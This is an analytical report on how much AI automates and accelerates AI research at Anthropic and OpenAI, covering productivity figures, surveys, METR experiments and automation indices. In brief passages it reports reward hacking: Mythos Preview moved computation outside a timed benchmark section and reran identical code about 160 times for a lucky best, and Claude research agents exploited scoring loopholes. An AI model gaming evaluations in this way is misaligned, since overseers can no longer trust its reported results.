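In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The volume was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. This timing makes AI the obvious cause, but Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A model that uses 200 lines for something a person would do in 50 quadruples the count without getting more done. Anthropic does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code, but a model could still write more than the task needs.

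Anthropic published much larger figures in October, in the prospectus for its share sale. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the "contributions" to the company's code in September, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the June and October figures measure the same thing, code per engineer took more than a year to rise eightfold and then rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

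The June and October figures may not count the same thing. The June figure is for merged lines and a "typical" engineer, which suggests a median, although the report's introduction says that engineers "on average" ship eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. The October figure is an average, which a few engineers running many agents could raise. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, an amended filing counts code contributed to the company's codebase. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) translates this as code incorporated into the codebase. That sounds close to merged lines, but neither filing, as reported, confirms that the method stayed the same.

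The two October figures are also hard to reconcile if both measure lines of code. People wrote nearly all the code in 2024. If the volume per engineer has since risen 45-fold and Claude writes 90% of it, the other 10% is still 4.5 times what an engineer wrote in 2024, even though some engineers at the company no longer write any code themselves. Automatic tools and gaps in the tracing may account for most of that 10%. The 90% may instead be a share of sets of changes, in which case a person's one-line correction counts as much as a thousand lines from Claude.

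The jump in the third quarter may be real, because Anthropic was using far more AI. Business Standard reports that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, the value of that use exceeded Anthropic's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay, for the first time. Code per engineer omits this cost and counts everything the agents produce as the engineer's output, however much computing power they use.

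Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. Infobae adds that the prospectus does not disclose how much of Claude's code reaches production without human changes. Infobae cites the specialist outlet AI News Today, which observed that the 90% figure also serves as advertising for Claude Code.

### Whether the code works

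Anthropic had Claude review records of Claude Code sessions and count a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what a solution would look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

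The weakness of the 76% rate is that one Claude model grades another's work, partly by what the user did. If the user misses a mistake and so doesn't correct it, the session may pass. The rate could also rise because engineers learn what to ask for, or because they check less carefully as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of work can also move the rate in the short term.

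Anthropic's staff disagree about whether other engineers can easily understand Claude's code and build on it. Many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, but this is an impression, and the company gives no measurements. In a more concrete test, Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over old changes to its codebase and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Claude can evidently find bugs that good engineers missed, but the test does not show how many false alarms it would have raised.

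### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Code output has also multiplied outside Anthropic. The company cites figures from GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, where developers saved about a billion sets of changes in 2025 and were on course for 14 billion in 2026. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how much finished software results from this growth. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on when each one began using AI tools. They then matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared their subsequent work.

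The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
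| Releases | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in lines came with only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still review the changes and manage the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which is so low that even an unlimited supply of code would increase output by only a limited amount. The number of new apps also rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase.

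The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. The study does not cover internal software, which is much of what a laboratory writes, and code for an experiment can be valuable even if nobody releases it. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching developers on their recent activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Whatever the exact numbers, lines of code grew so much faster than anything else they measured that neither Anthropic's eightfold increase nor its 45-fold one can be used to estimate how much faster the company builds models.

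### How much more staff think they produce

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI at all. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it finds the overall claim plausible.

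One problem with such estimates is that people tend to report how much faster they work, when the important question is how much more value they produce. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the academic spends a tenth of the week on the website and works at the old speed for the rest, the average speed-up is 3.9 times. But the website may be worth very little, which is why nobody built one before.

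Anthropic's report contains a similar case, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic counts them among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. The poll's wording should have excluded such work, but METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys include it anyway.

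METR asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know the research on overestimation, reported the smallest gains of any group.

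Even judgments of speed can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), and the developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. A fourfold gain in speed means that work takes 25% as long as it would without AI. If Anthropic's staff were off by the same 40 points, the work would really take 65% as long, making them about 1.5 times as fast. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but a plausible error could change the estimate substantially.

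Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, ten developers from the first study took 18% less time on their tasks, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, in case they were randomly assigned to do them without it. One said working without AI felt "like trying to get across the city walking". METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard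 to report how long a task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the same data and estimates a speed-up of between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall.

These experiments cannot show how much Mythos Preview helped Anthropic's researchers in 2026. They are mainly useful as a reason to be cautious about self-reports. They also become harder to run as the tools improve.

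Anthropic estimates that a fourfold gain in personal output speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of less than two, partly because experiments still need chips. The estimate appears in the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model. Anthropic also estimates that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity alone would require an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

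That statement implies that staff output has a small effect on the pace of progress. Suppose each 1% increase in output adds a fixed percentage to the pace. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold uplift in output, that percentage is about 0.19%, and a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. In the growth model of the previous section, this corresponds to a λ of 0.19 for labor when the supply of chips is fixed, far below the values around 1 in forecasts of an explosion. The company refers to its "best estimates" of this relationship but does not give them in the system card, so readers cannot check whether doubling the pace requires a 40-fold uplift.

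### Making training code faster

The evidence about research comes from tests in which Claude does part of the work. Anthropic runs one of these tests on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks for correctness. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025. Opus 4.5 later reached 16.5 times, Opus 4.6 reached 34, and Mythos Preview reached 52 in April 2026.

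The size of the 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a sign that Anthropic's models train 52 times faster. Reading it as 13 times the human result would also be a mistake, because speed-ups don't rise in proportion to human effort. For a related task, speeding up a low-level program called a kernel, Anthropic equates a 4-fold speed-up with one hour of expert work, a 200-fold one with eight hours, and a 300-fold one with 40 hours. The training-code test has no published estimate of how many hours a person would need to reach a 52-fold speed-up.

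The comparison between models is sounder, since they all started from the same code and faced the same goal. It shows very rapid improvement at a task with an automatic score. But a model can exploit such a score. In some runs Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part the test timed, a trick Anthropic had not seen in these evaluations before. The company excluded those runs and had people check the best results. During ordinary work on a different optimization, the same model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best.

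### A research project run by Claude

Optimizing code is a small part of research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an attempt to have Claude carry out a whole research project, on weak-to-strong supervision. This is the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model whose answers contain mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

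Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models and a task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and that of the strong model trained on correct answers could be recovered by training the strong model with only the weak model's help. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing findings on a forum, recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

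The agents had advantages that these numbers don't show. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were adjusting existing ones. The agents also worked far longer, since two people working seven eight-hour days put in 112 hours. And they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which gradually turned the test data into practice data. Wen and colleagues describe several ways the agents raised their score without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and when they tried to close the loopholes, the agents found new ones.

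The agents also needed some human direction. In the successful run, people gave each agent a different general approach to start from. Without this, the nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic writes that setting the direction was the only meaningful part people played, but that part was important, given how much difference it made.

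The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. In a harder test, the team applied a method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The team had chosen a method that recovered 78% of the gap between the small models, rather than the one that recovered 97%, and suspects that it did not use the method as well as it could have. One failed transfer does not prove that such methods cannot scale, but the project has not shown a gain on large models, which AI progress depends on.

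Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical where a computer can score the outcome, and that the hard part is now designing scores worth pursuing. In August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to other problems that came with scores. It had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception.

### Choosing the next step

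Most research questions have no such score, and progress depends on choosing well what to try next. Anthropic tested this ability on 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had taken a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

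Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers went wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. Selection alone can change the win rate between two equally good researchers. Suppose each proposes a next step at a large number of moments. The second will win 75% of the comparisons if we keep only the half of the moments at which the first researcher's proposals were worst, and 25% if we keep only the half at which they were best.

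Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and reported in a footnote that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic did this to check whether the judge was simply biased towards AI, and the low figure is good evidence that it was not. The result also allows a rough estimate of how Claude would do across a whole investigation. If a model won 64% of the time when people were about to go astray and 20% of the time otherwise, it would match them overall only if they went astray at about two-thirds of all decisions. Anthropic does not report how often they did, but experienced researchers presumably go astray less often than that.

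Hindsight probably exaggerated both results. The judge could see that the researcher's detour failed, but not whether Claude's alternative would have failed too, because nobody tried it. When the researcher made a strong move, the judge could see that it succeeded.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments, so their selection cannot explain why newer models did better. But with so few moments, chance alone could shift either percentage by about eight points. Anthropic fairly describes the trend as an "early signal" that models are improving at the judgments AI research depends on. A model that spots a detour could also help a researcher without having better judgment overall, provided the researcher can tell good advice from bad.

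### How Anthropic rates its models as researchers

When Anthropic judges a model's capabilities for safety purposes, it relies less on these tests than on daily experience. Mythos Preview beat strong human results on nearly every automated research task in the company's evaluations, so the tasks could no longer show that a model fell short. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The officer responsible for its safety policy made this judgment after talking to employees and watching how research progressed. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgment.

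In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Respondents complained that it could not manage an ambiguous task for a week, did not understand the organization's priorities, and lacked taste. It also failed to verify things. When a user asked a factual question about Anthropic's software, it gave two confident, contradictory answers, and did not run the simple test that settled the matter until the user told it to.

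During the first weeks of internal use, staff reported several cases in which they believed Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

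Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a newer model, Mythos 5. In June 2026, the same month as the report on AI building itself, it wrote in another system card that the model was "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research. METR's external testing was consistent with this.

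## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

The figures in Anthropic's June report came from separate tests, surveys and code counts, and couldn't be combined into the share of AI research that AI does. The agenda's telemetry question calls for more systematic measurement of both automation (how much of the work AI does) and acceleration (how much faster AI improves as a result). Automation is easier to measure because a company's records often show who wrote the code, who launched the experiment and who decided what to try next.

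### GovAI's fourteen metrics

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published two months before the agenda, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen things for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The paper came mainly from GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The researchers objected that the existing data consisted mostly of benchmark scores. Benchmarks test models on tidy problems, mainly in programming, whereas real research has vague goals, overlapping projects and slow feedback.

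Several of the metrics measure the work directly. For example, software could record how researchers spend their days by sorting what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If researchers moved from doing the work to instructing and checking agents, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss any thinking people do away from their computers, and employees might object to the surveillance.

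A company could also attach a short survey to the approval of each major decision, such as launching a large training run or dividing chips among teams. The survey would ask whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted more or less unchanged. This survey may be the most revealing of the fourteen metrics for recursive self-improvement, because a company could automate nearly all its programming while people still chose every research direction. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the answers as highly sensitive, which makes this metric among the hardest to publish. They also warn that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

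Other metrics give indirect evidence of automation, based on how a company is organized. They include the number of researchers, the share of computing power that goes to running the company's own models, and the share of the research budget that goes to computing power instead of staff. Headcount is the most ambiguous. It may fall as AI takes over work, but AI can also make each researcher more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until very little work still needs a person. The budget share is also ambiguous, since it rises both when AI replaces staff and when a company decides to train a bigger model.

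Because each metric can mislead, Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading them together. A growing role for AI in major decisions, combined with more defects in its work, would be more worrying than either trend alone. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company pulling far ahead, which is what a government would most want to know about.

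### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Measuring how much of AI research is automated requires a list of the tasks it involves. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a first attempt at such a list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Joe Kwon, who co-wrote the GovAI paper, also contributed to it. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its descriptions are too vague for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do.

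Epoch AI's own list has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware, and keeping the models that serve customers fast and reliable. Epoch AI split a task when AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It paid special attention to tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about whether AI can do them.

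Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic later adopted the scale, labeling its levels AL0 to AL5. The table uses illustrative examples to apply the scale to one job, watching a large training run and fixing what goes wrong.

| Level | Role of AI | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | An engineer watches the graphs and restarts the run when it fails. |
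| AL1 | Marginal: occasionally convenient, but the work does not change | The engineer asks a model what an unfamiliar error message means. |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | A model summarizes the logs and writes an alarm script. The engineer checks both and works out what went wrong. |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | Told to investigate a crash, an agent traces it to a faulty batch of data and writes a fix. The engineer chooses the fix and restarts the run. |
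| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request | Told to keep the run healthy until Friday, an agent watches it, diagnoses problems and prepares repairs. The engineer supervises and approves them. |
| AL5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent notices a problem, repairs it and resumes the run by itself. |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for what follows. At AL3 a person still makes the decisions and fits the pieces together, while at AL4 the AI does both and the person corrects its course and approves the result.

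The levels describe how people and AI divide the work but not its quality, so an AI could lead a task and produce mediocre work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects the list to go out of date. For instance, people need to write memos summarizing their results, but AI systems may share theirs in other ways. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of what people do now would miss those.

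### How Anthropic computes its index

On 17 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its measure of automation is a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The post also covered the monitoring of AI agents and how computing power is divided, including the share that goes to safety. Anthropic set out its methods so that other laboratories could use them too, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

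The Anthropic procedure has six steps:

1. For each week of July 2026, sample 20% of the relevant staff.
2. Extract about 15,000 tasks from their work records, which include Slack messages and other documents.
3. Group similar tasks into 542 "nodes".
4. Freeze this basket of work, so that the figures for different months refer to the same kinds of task.
5. Have one Claude model gather evidence of how people and AI did the work, and another assign an automation level.
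6. Compare Claude's levels with ratings from staff.

Freezing the basket prevents shifts in how staff spend their time from changing the measured share of work that Claude leads. Suppose Claude leads data cleaning but not experiment design. Without a fixed basket, Claude's share would rise if staff spent twice as much time on data cleaning next month, even though Claude had taken over nothing new. Statisticians who measure inflation also follow a fixed basket, so that a change in what people buy does not look like a change in prices.

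Using two models also has an advantage, because the one that assigns the level does not choose its own evidence. But both are versions of Claude, so they may miss the same things.

### What the index found

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By subtraction, about 65% was at AL3 and less than 10% was at the three lowest levels. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "also collaborates with staffers" on about 90% of their work, but this counts the 26% twice because the 90% already includes it.

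The jump from under 1% to 26% may overstate how abruptly Claude's role changed, because the share of work above a threshold can rise sharply when many tasks are just below it. If all the work that Claude now leads was at AL3 in February, the average level across the basket rose by only about a quarter of a step.

Crossing that line still matters. Wheatley says Anthropic is concerned that AI will begin to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. An engineer who only approves finished work may also understand it less well than one who assembled it.

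The absence of AL5 is harder to interpret. Under Anthropic's description of this level, the AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. The top level of Epoch AI's scale allows "little or no human involvement", so some work could reach that level but not AL5. If Anthropic requires a person to approve every change of a certain kind, that work cannot reach AL5 however capable Claude becomes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest publishing a list of the actions AI may take without human approval, which would help to distinguish the limits of Claude's abilities from the limits set by Anthropic's rules.

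In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was well below its engineers in ability. The August result is consistent with this, because a supervisor can hand over most of a task to someone less capable and correct the mistakes.

### Claude as the judge

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic's main check is to compare Claude's ratings with those of staff. Claude and staff assigned exactly the same level 59% of the time, while pairs of staff did so 35% of the time. Agreement within one level was 97%.

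The numbers do not show that Claude is a better judge than the staff, because a rater can agree with staff more often than they agree with each other just by choosing the middle level. Suppose that, on a typical task, a quarter of staff would choose AL2, half AL3 and a quarter AL4. Two randomly chosen staff members would agree 37.5% of the time, while a rater who always chose AL3 would agree with a randomly chosen staff member 50% of the time. The 35% does show that people who know the work interpret the levels quite differently.

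The 97% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rater who chose AL3 every time, without looking at any evidence, would be within one level of everything from AL2 to AL4, which probably covers nearly all the work in the basket. The headline figure also depends on distinguishing AL3 from AL4, which are only one level apart. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no errors in the other direction, the true share for August would be about 19%, not 26%.

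An error of this kind would distort the trend less, provided it stayed the same from month to month. It might change if Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer model. The company could check for this by having both models rate the same months.

The available records may also overstate AI's share of the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. If a researcher realizes on a walk that an approach is hopeless, the only record may be a one-line message, while the agent that then tries the alternative leaves thousands of lines of logs. A model that reconstructs the project from these records could easily give the agent too much credit.

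Outsiders could test for this by rating a sample of the same work and interviewing the people who did it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. Their duties would include monitoring metrics like these. METR has since had extensive access for a study of acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

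### A basket of work from July

Cheap AI changes which tasks are worth doing. The previous section described more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026 that would not otherwise have happened. If jobs like these were common in July, the basket includes them, and Claude presumably leads many of them without having taken them over from anyone. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, raised this objection to measures of AI's share of work in general, calling them "relatively useless" because having AI changes what a company does.

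The objection is too strong as a criticism of the index. A laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the work poses different oversight problems from one where AI leads almost none, regardless of who used to do that work. But the objection does limit what one can conclude about people being replaced.

The frozen basket will also become outdated. Anthropic's researchers might come to spend most of their time on work that was rare in July 2026, such as settling conflicts between teams of agents. The index could then approach 100% while people were as busy and as necessary as ever. It could also understate AI's share if agents took up new kinds of research that no July task resembles. Statisticians who measure inflation update their basket regularly for the same reason, and link the old series to the new one. Anthropic could do this too, although each update would make long-term comparisons harder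 to interpret.

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes a chart of automation levels that begins in August 2025, almost a year before the July basket of tasks, so the ratings for earlier months are reconstructions. Some of the July tasks may hardly have existed in February, and staff may misremember how much help they had half a year ago. The figure of under 1% is therefore less reliable than the 26%, although an error of a few points would still leave a steep rise.

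*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The prediction that Claude will lead the research continues a trend that Anthropic has measured. But full automation would require work to reach AL5, for which every measurement so far is zero. The remaining tasks may also be harder than those Claude already leads.

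### Why 26% is not a speed-up

The index does not measure the speed of research, though Ghaffary called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. In a risk report written in the month the 26% figure covers, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

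Amdahl's law shows that the same index value can correspond to very different speedups in research. If the shares for August describe how long the work used to take, tasks that Claude now leads took 26% of the time, tasks on which it collaborates took 65%, and the rest took 9%. If Claude makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the collaborative work twice as fast, the whole takes 44% of the original time and research goes 2.3 times as fast. If the gains are only threefold and 1.2-fold, the whole takes 72% of the time and research goes 1.4 times as fast. Neither calculation includes the time that experiments spend waiting for chips.

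Estimates of how much higher productivity speeds up AI progress differ widely. Anthropic implied in its system card for Mythos Preview that staff would need to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about five times would be enough, if that means everyone working five times as fast. The effect of a 26% automation share on when the next model arrives could therefore vary widely, depending on which estimate is right.

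### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic introduced its index, OpenAI published figures of its own. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Cawley, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, 2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days.

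This claim is about what a system can do, whereas Anthropic's index is about how a company's work gets done. A model might be able to complete a task lasting several days but seldom be given one. The definition also sets no success rate, and OpenAI both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

Much of the supporting evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000. For every eight hours that people worked, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days.

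This last figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. If every researcher left one agent running day and night, the figure would be 3.0, even if the agents spent the night repeating a failed experiment. Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026) nevertheless presented it in the headline as an intern doing three days' work in eight hours.

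OpenAI also used Epoch AI's framework, sorting what its agents did into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Agent use grew across the phases between January and August, although agents were still rarely used for high-level planning. Anthropic, using the same framework, starts with the work its staff do and measures how much of it AI performs. OpenAI starts with its agents' activity, so its count leaves out work that researchers do without agents and cannot show AI's share of the research.

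OpenAI also reports how often its agents succeed, which the index leaves out. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often they succeed without human help on tasks grouped by how long a person would need. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed more tasks with help. Spider's Web reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September had needed at least one human intervention. The longest tasks intended for the "intern" last several days, so it probably needs a good deal of supervision on them.

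Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, the job in the table above, but in 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. A coarser list than Epoch AI's might easily combine launching and monitoring a run into one task, and the average success rate would then be inaccurate for both.

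In the November update, OpenAI also reports asking researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that a team with agents and 60% of its people would be as good as the full team without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR found when it asked technical workers about the value of their work. In answer to a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power. These trades are hypothetical, and someone who had to choose which colleagues to lose might answer differently.

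By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day, about four times the August figure. OpenAI had already warned that the pace of progress would probably rise more slowly than such metrics. Experiments per researcher, for instance, had reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also added a lot of computing power.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since argued that measuring how far AI replaces researchers misses something crucial. *Perplexity and Intelligence* singles out research on the algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The essay considers it conceivable that AI will make a rapid series of fundamental advances there as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. If so, a single node in Anthropic's basket could matter more than hundreds of others, yet the overall share of research done by AI would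 barely change when AI began to lead that node. OpenAI's models improved much faster in 2026 than before, which the essay attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

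## Measuring whether AI progress is getting faster

Anthropic's Automation Index covers only half of the agenda's telemetry question. The other half is the "aggregate speed" of AI research. To measure it, researchers need a metric of model capability, results for models from different dates, and a way to tell a real change of pace from noise. Most attempts use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index as the metric.

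### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that METR expects it to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has a set of more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays professionals to do many of them as quickly as they can, and estimates how long the others would take. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

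probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR chooses h and β to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In an analysis of its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With a β of 0.6, which roughly matches METR's figures for this model, Opus 4.6 would complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The success rate falls so gradually as tasks get longer that the horizon for 80% success is only about 1.2 hours.

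Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so it does not mean that the model works alone for 12 hours. It also does not mean that the model can do half of the jobs that take an employee 12 hours, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, like freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would need less time. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and goals, and agents do worse on messier work.

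In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend when it released a larger set of tasks in January 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

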